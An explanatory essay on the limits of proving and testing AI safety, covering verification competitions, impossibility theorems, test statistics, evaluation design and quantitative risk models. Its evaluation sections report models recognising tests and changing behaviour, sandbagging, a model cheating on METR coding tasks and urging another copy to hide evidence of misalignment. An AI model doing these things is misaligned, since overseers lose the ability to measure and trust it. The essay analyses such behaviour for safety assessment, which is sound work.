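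A claim that a property holds is also harder to check than a counterexample. Anyone can test a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, so if two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that claims a violation to produce a counterexample. A false claim of proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds one. To catch some of these errors, the competition includes problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

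### Language models

Modern language models are transformers, a type of network whose outputs are harder to bound because it multiplies and rescales values that all depend on the input. One set of problems in the competition uses two transformers that classify images. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. Tegmark puts a large language model at around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many.

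According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main formal verification techniques still work only for small networks. Most defences for language models have no provable guarantee, including training on human feedback, the standard way of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The paper predicts that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Progress on ACAS Xu makes this plausible, but proving one property of a large model would still be far from proving that the model is safe.

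Some researchers are trying to avoid bounding the whole network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for exact correspondences between kinds of transformer and simpler abstract machines that mathematicians already know how to analyse. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for bounding the probability of rare unsafe outputs, and criticises earlier methods for giving estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. A sound bound would be an advance, but the probability depends on how the cases are generated, and a fraudster can choose his words in a different way.

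The competition includes one set of problems about language, called safeNLP. It covers the risks that a chatbot will hide from users that it is not human or give harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the points into two classes. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the small network puts every point in the box into the right class.

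Such a network could serve as a filter in front of a larger system, but the proof does not cover the language model that turns sentences into points. A rewording that nobody generated may also fall outside the box, which is only a substitute for the set of all sentences with the same meaning, because nobody knows how to define that set exactly.

### Why "harmless" is harder to specify than "at most 500 dollars"

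Anyone can tell whether a payment exceeds 500 dollars by reading one number in one message, but whether the message causes harm depends on what happens after it leaves the system. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to a remote database and trigger a fault that the database's owners have never noticed. To prove that the program never causes this kind of harm, engineers would need a description of every system it could reach, including the faults nobody has found.

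People's reactions also make safety hard to prove. A chatbot's answer may be true and harmless to the person who asked, but mislead and harm someone who later reads it out of context. Even a much weaker requirement, that the chatbot treat all rewordings of a question alike, cannot yet be stated exactly. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers have no adequate mathematical model of text and of the changes that preserve its meaning.

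For the refund agent, engineers could prove that the guard pays only to the card the customer used, or that it never pays twice for the same order, because each rule compares entries in the firm's records. They could not prove that the agent refunds only customers who deserve it. That depends on whether the parcel arrived broken, which the records do not show. The firm could require a photograph of the damage and prove that the guard enforces this rule, but fraudsters could satisfy it with fake photographs.

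### Proofs about the software around a model

The *Singapore Consensus* names three targets for formal verification: code written by AI, the scaffolding that connects a model to its tools and data, and the measures that contain it. All three are ordinary software, and automatic software verification is an established field. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition for tools that check such programs.

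These proofs need not depend on the size of the model. The proof about the refund guard treats the agent as a source of arbitrary messages, so it stays valid if the firm replaces the agent with a model a thousand times larger. The firm would also want a proof that the agent can reach the payment system only through the guard. If a forgotten administrator password gave the agent another route, the theorem about the guard would still be true, but it would be useless because the agent could bypass the guard.

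AI may make such proofs much easier to produce. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes how a person could write a specification and an AI system could produce a program and a proof that the program meets it. Nobody has to trust the AI system or understand the proof, because a small program can check the proof.

He also reports a small demonstration in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers, an automated procedure extracted its method as a Python program, and a verification tool proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof applies to the extracted program, which would then have to replace the network. This approach works for addition because the method is short and everyone agrees what the right answer is. The *Singapore Consensus* illustrates the approach's limit with a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises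 her mother the way her brain does.

AI has reduced the labour needed to build verification tools, as the 2026 competition shows. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. A few years ago, a tool of this quality would have taken a specialist research group much longer to build.

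But Vibecheck is a verifier written by AI rather than a proof. Its users have to trust the AI's code because the competition does not yet require proofs that a small checker could examine. Making proofs easier to produce also does not help the firm choose the right limits to prove.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics think the effort is bound to fail because mathematicians have shown that verification is impossible. They usually mean Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

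For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever break a refund limit by paying out more than 500 dollars. Given any program A that makes no payments, we can write a program B that runs A and then pays out 600 dollars if A finishes. B breaks the limit exactly when A finishes, so a procedure that could check every program against the limit could also tell whether any such program A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

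The theorem still allows engineers to prove that a particular program respects the limit, as the firm's engineers did for the guard. It also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" or one that handles only a restricted class of programs. Defenders of formal methods add that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify and refuse to use those that nobody can verify. This is a good answer for guards and payment systems, but less so for language models, because developers train them rather than design their inner workings.

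The theorem does not apply to a network that classifies images, because the network always stops after a fixed number of steps and there are finitely many digital images. A computer could in principle try them all, but the number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 7,399 digits. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims to have found a different limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. Hasan represents one interaction with an AI system as a string x that contains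 the input, the output and the policy, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

His theorem assumes a proof system that proves only true statements, whose proofs a computer can list one by one, and which can express statements about P and K. For any such system, there is a threshold above which it cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one for a given n, and print the x that the proof is about. The program needs little more than a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes only about log n symbols to write, so for large n the program is much shorter than n symbols. But it prints x, so the complexity of x is less than n, which contradicts what the system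 proved.

The theorem also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length comply with the policy. There are too few short programs to print all of these strings, so some compliant interactions are highly complex, and the theorem applies to real cases.

Hasan's theorem does not imply, as Hasan infers, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The theorem is about proving two claims together, that an interaction complies and that it is complex, and the second claim is enough to make the combination unprovable. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that proof systems cannot establish high complexity. A verifier only has to prove compliance. If a customer pastes a million random characters into the chat and the agent refunds 40 dollars, the record is extremely complex, but comparing 40 with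 the limit of 500 proves that it complies.

For some policies, a sound proof system cannot prove every compliant case. One such policy is that a program will never pay more than 500 dollars, however long it runs. This limit follows from Turing's result, not from the complexity of individual interactions. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output for a fixed checker to examine. This is sensible engineering, but the checker is a fixed verifier by his own definition, so his remedy would fail for complex interactions if his conclusion were correct.

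### The dispute over feasibility

The more serious objections are practical. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans before making it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, replies in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

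His figure is rhetorical, but the task is still difficult. Deducing what a new virus would do to a person would require the laws that govern the body, a way to calculate their consequences, and a description of the body's initial state. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of a very simple bacterial cell's life was a notable achievement. In 2024, researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

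Defenders of the proposal answer that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models built on them. Even if this is true, it meets only the first of the three requirements. Engineers cannot calculate a cell's behaviour from particle physics, so they use approximations that suit a particular purpose, and a proof would need a bound on the error of each one. Such bounds are realistic for a lock or a circuit, but nobody has them for an immune system.

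A better reply is to prove something narrower. Engineers could prove that a machine will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This rule is as exact as the limit on refunds and requires no simulation of the body, but it has the same weakness, because it does not cover a pathogen missing from the list. Allowing only sequences on an approved list would cover unknown pathogens too, but it would block most new research. A cautious specification can thus make up for a missing model of the body, but it makes the system less useful. The objections about physics and biology are strong against proofs that a useful, open-ended system does no harm, but they have little force against proofs that a system stays within a narrow set of actions.

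Hatfield-Dodds makes three broader criticisms. The first is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant. The 2026 results support him on size. He goes too far on rounding, because verifiers can account for it. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does so on ordinary processors, according to its developers.

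His second criticism is that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would prefer developers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. The refund case partly supports him, because only threat modelling would reveal the fraud by small refunds. But once the firm knows about the fraud, a proof that the guard enforces a daily limit assures it, as threat modelling cannot, that no message from the agent will get past the limit, however cleverly a fraudster manipulates the agent.

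Finally, he welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so firms will go on using learned models. Building only tools that give advice does not help either, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by putting it in a loop that carries out each piece of advice. This seems right. The refund firm, for example, wants a language model because no explicit program can handle complaints in ordinary English, and the guard does not improve the model's judgement.

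A proof also has to apply to the system people use. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the one that was verified. Cryptography offers a partial solution. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which can prove in under 25 seconds that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, computed a result correctly. The proof is about 101 kilobytes. zkGPT does not yet work for long generated texts, and it shows only that the computation was correct, not that the result is safe. For a physical device such as a DNA synthesiser, inspectors would still have to check that the machine matches its description.

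Tegmark believes that such difficulties must be overcome because trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superhumanly intelligent adversary. In *Provably Safe AI*, he calls for proofs that certain harms are physically impossible, since no intelligence can break the laws of physics. This is a good reason to want such proofs, but it doesn't show that we can produce them. An intelligent adversary would also look for a false assumption in the proof or a harm missing from its specification, and it could exploit either without breaking the laws of physics.

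His policy proposal is more moderate. He would make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, without at least a quantitative bound on its risks. He compares this with the ban on selling a drug without figures for how many patients suffer side effects. The comparison supports requiring numbers but not proofs, because drug companies find the rate of side effects by testing the drug on a sample of patients, not by deducing it from a model of the body.

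## How much safety can testing establish?

A single error in testing shows that the refund agent can make wrong refunds. If it makes none in 3,000 test conversations, the firm still can't rule them out, because the next conversation may bring the first failure, however many tests the agent has passed. Passing results do give evidence about how often the agent fails, which a short calculation can quantify.

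### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes a wrong refund with the same probability p in every conversation, and the conversations are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability of n conversations without a wrong refund is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A large p makes a clean record unlikely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with one, set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

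p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at most about one in twenty series of n trials would have no failures. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

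For the refund agent, 3,000 clean conversations give an upper bound of 1 wrong refund in 1,000, or 50 in a year of 50,000 conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 conversations are too few to show it. To lower the bound to one wrong refund a year, the firm would need 150,000 clean conversations. If the testers had seen one wrong refund among the 3,000, the bound would have risen from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 79 a year. The first failure therefore raises the bound only moderately, and is more useful because engineers can look for its cause.

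The rule also applies to the earlier example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. At 95 percent confidence, that record is compatible with as many as 3 failures per million miles. A vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of completing its first million without a failure.

The bound applies only to the kind of case the testers sampled. The firm tested its agent with ordinary customers, so the 3,000 results do not bound how often it would pay a fraudster.

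### Rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large test. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

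| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The failure rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

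The first row assumes a perfect record, which no large fleet will have. Researchers would have to wait for about 96 deaths to measure the death rate to within 20 percent. With the figures in the last row, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Smaller differences take more miles to detect, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but the manufacturer would probably change the software along the way, so the early miles would come from a version no longer in use.

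Engineers set far stricter targets for software that controls an airliner. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

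To try to save time, engineers can test a program, repair each bug they find, and extrapolate from how fast the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

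Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. He and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Having several separately written versions of a program vote on each answer does not avoid this problem. The low failure rate would then depend on the versions failing independently, and no practical experiment can confirm that at such low rates.

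Testing may still establish that a system meets an extreme target if the system receives few inputs and testers can run each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

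The refund agent is closer to these exceptions than to an airliner. It has 50,000 conversations a year, few enough that the firm could plausibly simulate 150,000 customers. But someone would still have to decide whether each refund was right, which can take longer than the conversation.

By the rule of three, the firm's figure of 1 in 10,000 per year for a ruinous fraud would require a record of 30,000 years of operation without one. The firm cannot get that figure from operating records, so it has to use a risk model.

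### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, while a Bayesian analysis also uses what people had reason to believe before the test. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then gives more weight to the rates that would have made the test results likely.

If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the rate lies below about 3/n with 95 percent probability after n clean trials. This is the same number as before, but now it is a statement about the rate itself. The same calculation gives the probability that the next m trials will also be clean:

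(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 conversations without a wrong refund, there is about an even chance that the next 3,000 will have none either. The chance of a whole year without one is about 6 percent.

Relevant experience improves these odds. Suppose an earlier version of the agent handled 27,000 conversations without a wrong refund, and the firm believes the new version is equally reliable. Pooling the two records gives 30,000 clean conversations and an upper bound of five wrong refunds a year. But nine-tenths of that evidence concerns the old version, so the bound depends on the firm's belief that the new one is as reliable. That belief is hard to defend if the firm has replaced the language model inside the agent.

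Prior evidence helps more with a component that may have no faults. Suppose reviewers think there is a 50 percent chance that the program that totals each day's refunds has no faults, and they expect any fault to affect one transaction in 1,000. After 3,000 correct transactions, that chance rises to 95 percent. If a fault would affect only one transaction in a million, the chance stays at about 50 percent, because the program would almost certainly process 3,000 transactions correctly even with the fault. Confidence that a program has no rare faults has to come mostly from other sources, such as a proof, a code review or long use.

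### When the test is a poor sample of use

All these calculations assume that the test conversations are an independent, random sample of the conversations the agent will have. If the testers wrote 100 complaints and had a program reword each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may contain little more information than 100 would. The bound could then be as high as 3 in 100, or 1,500 wrong refunds a year.

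In a paper of 13 November 2026 on the design of safety evaluations, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discussed several ways a test can misrepresent use. According to Business Standard, Anthropic criticises single-question tests because a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-ups. In one example, a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

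A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, even if nobody is trying to mislead it. Suppose a model answers 3,000 single questions without a failure, so that the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 answers. The chance of a failure in a 20-answer conversation could then be as high as about 2 percent, even if the later answers are no riskier than the first.

Anthropic also questions what some tests measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in crisis may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Ryan adds in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options. She quotes Anthropic's conclusion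 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". This advice comes from a developer, not an independent auditor, but it is credible partly because Anthropic relies on such scores when it calls a new model safer than the previous one.

Grading can also introduce errors. Companies increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and Anthropic cautions that such a grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. If a grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results support only the bound that 1,500 would support with a perfect grader. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. The model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60 percent of cases. Judging research is more subjective than checking a refund, so this figure is weak evidence about graders in general, but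 it shows why developers need to compare a grader with human experts on the task in question.

Fraudsters cause a different problem because they search for failures. Suppose each attempt to trick the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A fraudster who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and he can then reuse the successful wording and share it. His later attempts may succeed nearly every time, whatever the failure rate was in the test. The firm can hire people to attack the agent before launch. If they find nothing in a month, that is evidence about attackers with similar skill and patience, but the firm can't calculate a failure rate from it because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

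A test is also weaker evidence of safety if developers use it to shape the system. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this objection to the system card for Claude 4, the safety report that accompanied the model. According to the card, Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide that training. nostalgebraist infers an unstated rule that the company would keep training until the model passed enough of the tests, then release it. Under such a rule, any released model would have passed enough of the tests, so passing is weak evidence of safety. Developers can reduce the problem by holding back some tests until training is over, but if the model fails those tests and they train it again, they will need new ones.

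### Capabilities that a test fails to draw out

Some tests ask whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that breaks into a test network has at least that much skill, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

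The number of attempts alone can greatly affect whether a model succeeds at a task. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but a user who can try 100 times has a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, an online critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies underestimate their models because they do too little elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It adds that they share too little information for outsiders to judge the size of the underestimate. It also says that the companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, should indicate that a model is safe. This last claim is easier to check, since anyone can read the reports.

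Barnett and Thiergart consider the missing upper bound a fundamental limit of current methods, and conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety. They accept that evaluators can assess some risks of misuse with enough effort. If a skilled team with good tools cannot get dangerous help from a model, a less skilled criminal with the same tools probably cannot either. This inference weakens when better tools appear, and it offers less reassurance about what a model might do on its own initiative.

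### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Anthropic reported in its 2026 Risk Report that in some scenarios its models recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic thinks the models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, because the methods for measuring this are imperfect.

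A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic mentions that a person might instruct it to do so. A model might also choose to sandbag, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Sandbagging makes it harder to find an upper bound, because even skilful elicitation may fail if the model is working against it.

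The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the refund agent recognises a fraction q of the test conversations and makes no wrong refunds in those. Only the other conversations show how it behaves in use, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − q)n)

If q is one half, 3,000 clean conversations are consistent with up to 100 wrong refunds a year instead of 50. If q is 90 percent, the limit rises to 500. If the agent recognises every test, its clean record sets no limit on wrong refunds, however many conversations the testers add.

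To correct the bound, the firm would need a reliable value for q. Researchers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count can miss cases. Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested changes behaviour in some scenarios shows that the problem exists, but it does not give a value of q for the refund agent or any other system.

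Making tests more realistic should lower q. Anthropic has built scenarios from transcripts of real internal work and added realistic computer infrastructure. However, realistic tests can be dangerous when the model can act. According to Ryan, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders, but it also removes part of the setting in which people will use the model. Anthropic plans to maintain other arguments for safety alongside realistic testing.

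### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

A model can also invalidate a measurement by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

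METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under this rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

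Each scoring rule has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability to do the task that it has not shown, although finding a hidden answer also takes skill, sometimes of a worrying kind. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. More runs might narrow each interval, but they would not settle which rule to use. The interval from 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty under only one scoring rule, and it contains neither of the other two estimates.

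METR still concluded that the model was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

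METR finds the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected other incidents and shared them. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The inference is fairly weak, because detecting open misbehaviour does not show that OpenAI would detect misbehaviour a model tries to hide.

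METR's own assessment supports this doubt. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR warned that it could become more concerned if a future model shows far fewer faults, because the model may have learned to evade detection. To check this, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not give them.

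## What does a quantitative estimate of AI risk mean?

The refund firm's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruinous fraud each year comes from a risk model, which is a chain or network of events leading to harm, with a probability or quantity for each step. Nobody can estimate the overall risk from experience, so the model breaks it into smaller questions for which some evidence exists. The meaning of the final number depends on the answers to those questions and on the assumptions used to combine them.

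### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers usually build such a model with an event tree or a fault tree. An event tree starts from a triggering event and branches wherever things could turn out differently. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

The firm's event tree starts with an organised attack, in which fraudsters set out to extract millions of dollars in small refunds. Based on the experience of similar retailers, the analysts expect one such attack every ten years. The tree first branches on whether the attackers deceive the agent, which the analysts think will happen 5 percent of the time. It branches again at the daily reconciliation, when staff compare the day's refunds with the goods returned. The analysts give the attackers a 2 percent chance of escaping that check for long enough to take 10 million dollars.

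| Outcome | Calculation | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No organised attack | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The agent refuses to pay | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| The agent pays, but reconciliation exposes the fraud | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.0049 |
| Ruinous fraud | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying the last probability by the loss of 10 million dollars gives an expected loss of 1,000 dollars a year, although the firm will lose nothing in nearly every year.

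A fault tree can show where the 2 percent comes from. Suppose reconciliation fails if forged return records fool the staff (probability 0.01), if the staff skip the check (0.008), or if a software fault leaves refunds out of the daily list (0.002). Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with an OR gate. If they are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is

1 − (0.99 × 0.992 × 0.998) ≈ 0.02

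An AND gate joins causes that must all occur and multiplies their probabilities. The ruinous fraud requires an attack, a deceived agent and a failed reconciliation, so the fault tree gives the same probability as the event tree, 1 in 10,000.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use both gates to model the misuse of AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They note that a gate would normally include a "leak" term for causes that nobody has modelled, but they set it to zero for simplicity. The firm's tree does the same, so its figure of 1 in 10,000 excludes the risk that a corrupt employee bypasses the whole chain by approving the refunds himself.

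### Errors in the steps

Each of the firm's three inputs is partly a guess. Suppose the analysts give each an error factor of 3, meaning they are 90 percent sure the true value lies between a third of their estimate and three times it. Analysts often describe this kind of uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

If the three errors are independent, an estimate that is too high will often offset one that is too low. The logarithms of the error factors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the factor for the whole chain is

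3^√3 ≈ 6.7

The analysts can therefore be 90 percent sure that the annual probability lies between about 1 in 67,000 and 1 in 1,500. If all three estimates are too low by a factor of 3, the errors multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the true probability is 1 in 370. This could realistically happen if one optimistic analyst supplied all three estimates.

The log-normal distribution is also lopsided. A quantity can exceed its middle value by much more than it can fall below it, so the average is higher than the middle value. With these error factors, the average probability is about 1 in 5,100, nearly twice the middle estimate, and the expected loss is about 2,000 dollars a year instead of 1,000. Multiplying three best guesses and treating the result as an average therefore underestimates the expected loss, even if every guess is fair.

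### Errors in the connections

An analyst can also go wrong by multiplying probabilities that do not belong together. The probability of a chain of events is

P(attack) × P(agent deceived | attack) × P(reconciliation fails | attack and agent deceived)

The last factor has to apply to attackers who have already deceived the agent. Suppose the analysts took their 2 percent from the firm's records, which show that staff miss 2 percent of irregular refunds. Most of those refunds are ordinary mistakes. Fraudsters whose forged documents deceive the agent may well deceive the staff too, because the staff look at the same documents.

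If such attackers escape reconciliation half the time, the probability of a ruinous fraud is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. That is 25 times the original estimate, nearly as large an error as if all three estimates had been too low by a factor of 3. More data on ordinary refunds would not correct it. Even if the firm checked another 10,000 and confirmed the 2 percent, its estimate for organised fraud would still be 25 times too low.

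The frequency of attacks may also depend on the other steps, because more groups will try once word spreads that the agent is easy to deceive. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. But they acknowledge that their models do not link the number of attackers to the probability of success.

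### SaferAI's estimates of cyber risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that established risk analysis is still applied comparatively little to the most advanced AI systems. One of the first systematic attempts, from the research organisation SaferAI, is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much AI increases the harm from cyber attacks.

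AI companies typically test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if it has, apply a set of safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves the risk itself unmeasured, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Their own method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
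3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its results on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI at various levels of ability.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of total harm.

The researchers classified attacks by attacker, target and method, and kept those that were realistic, historically common and likely to benefit from AI. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Between these extremes are data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks that overload a website, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. In each scenario, the harm in a year is

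number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each tactic the attack requires. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, sorts them into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. For each scenario, the researchers selected the tactics an attacker needs and assumed that failure at any of them defeats the attack.

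The fifth step is the hardest, because no data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware victims. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular task but nothing harder, and then to estimate a factor for attackers who had full use of that system.

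Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They studied only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced about 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and estimated everything again. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

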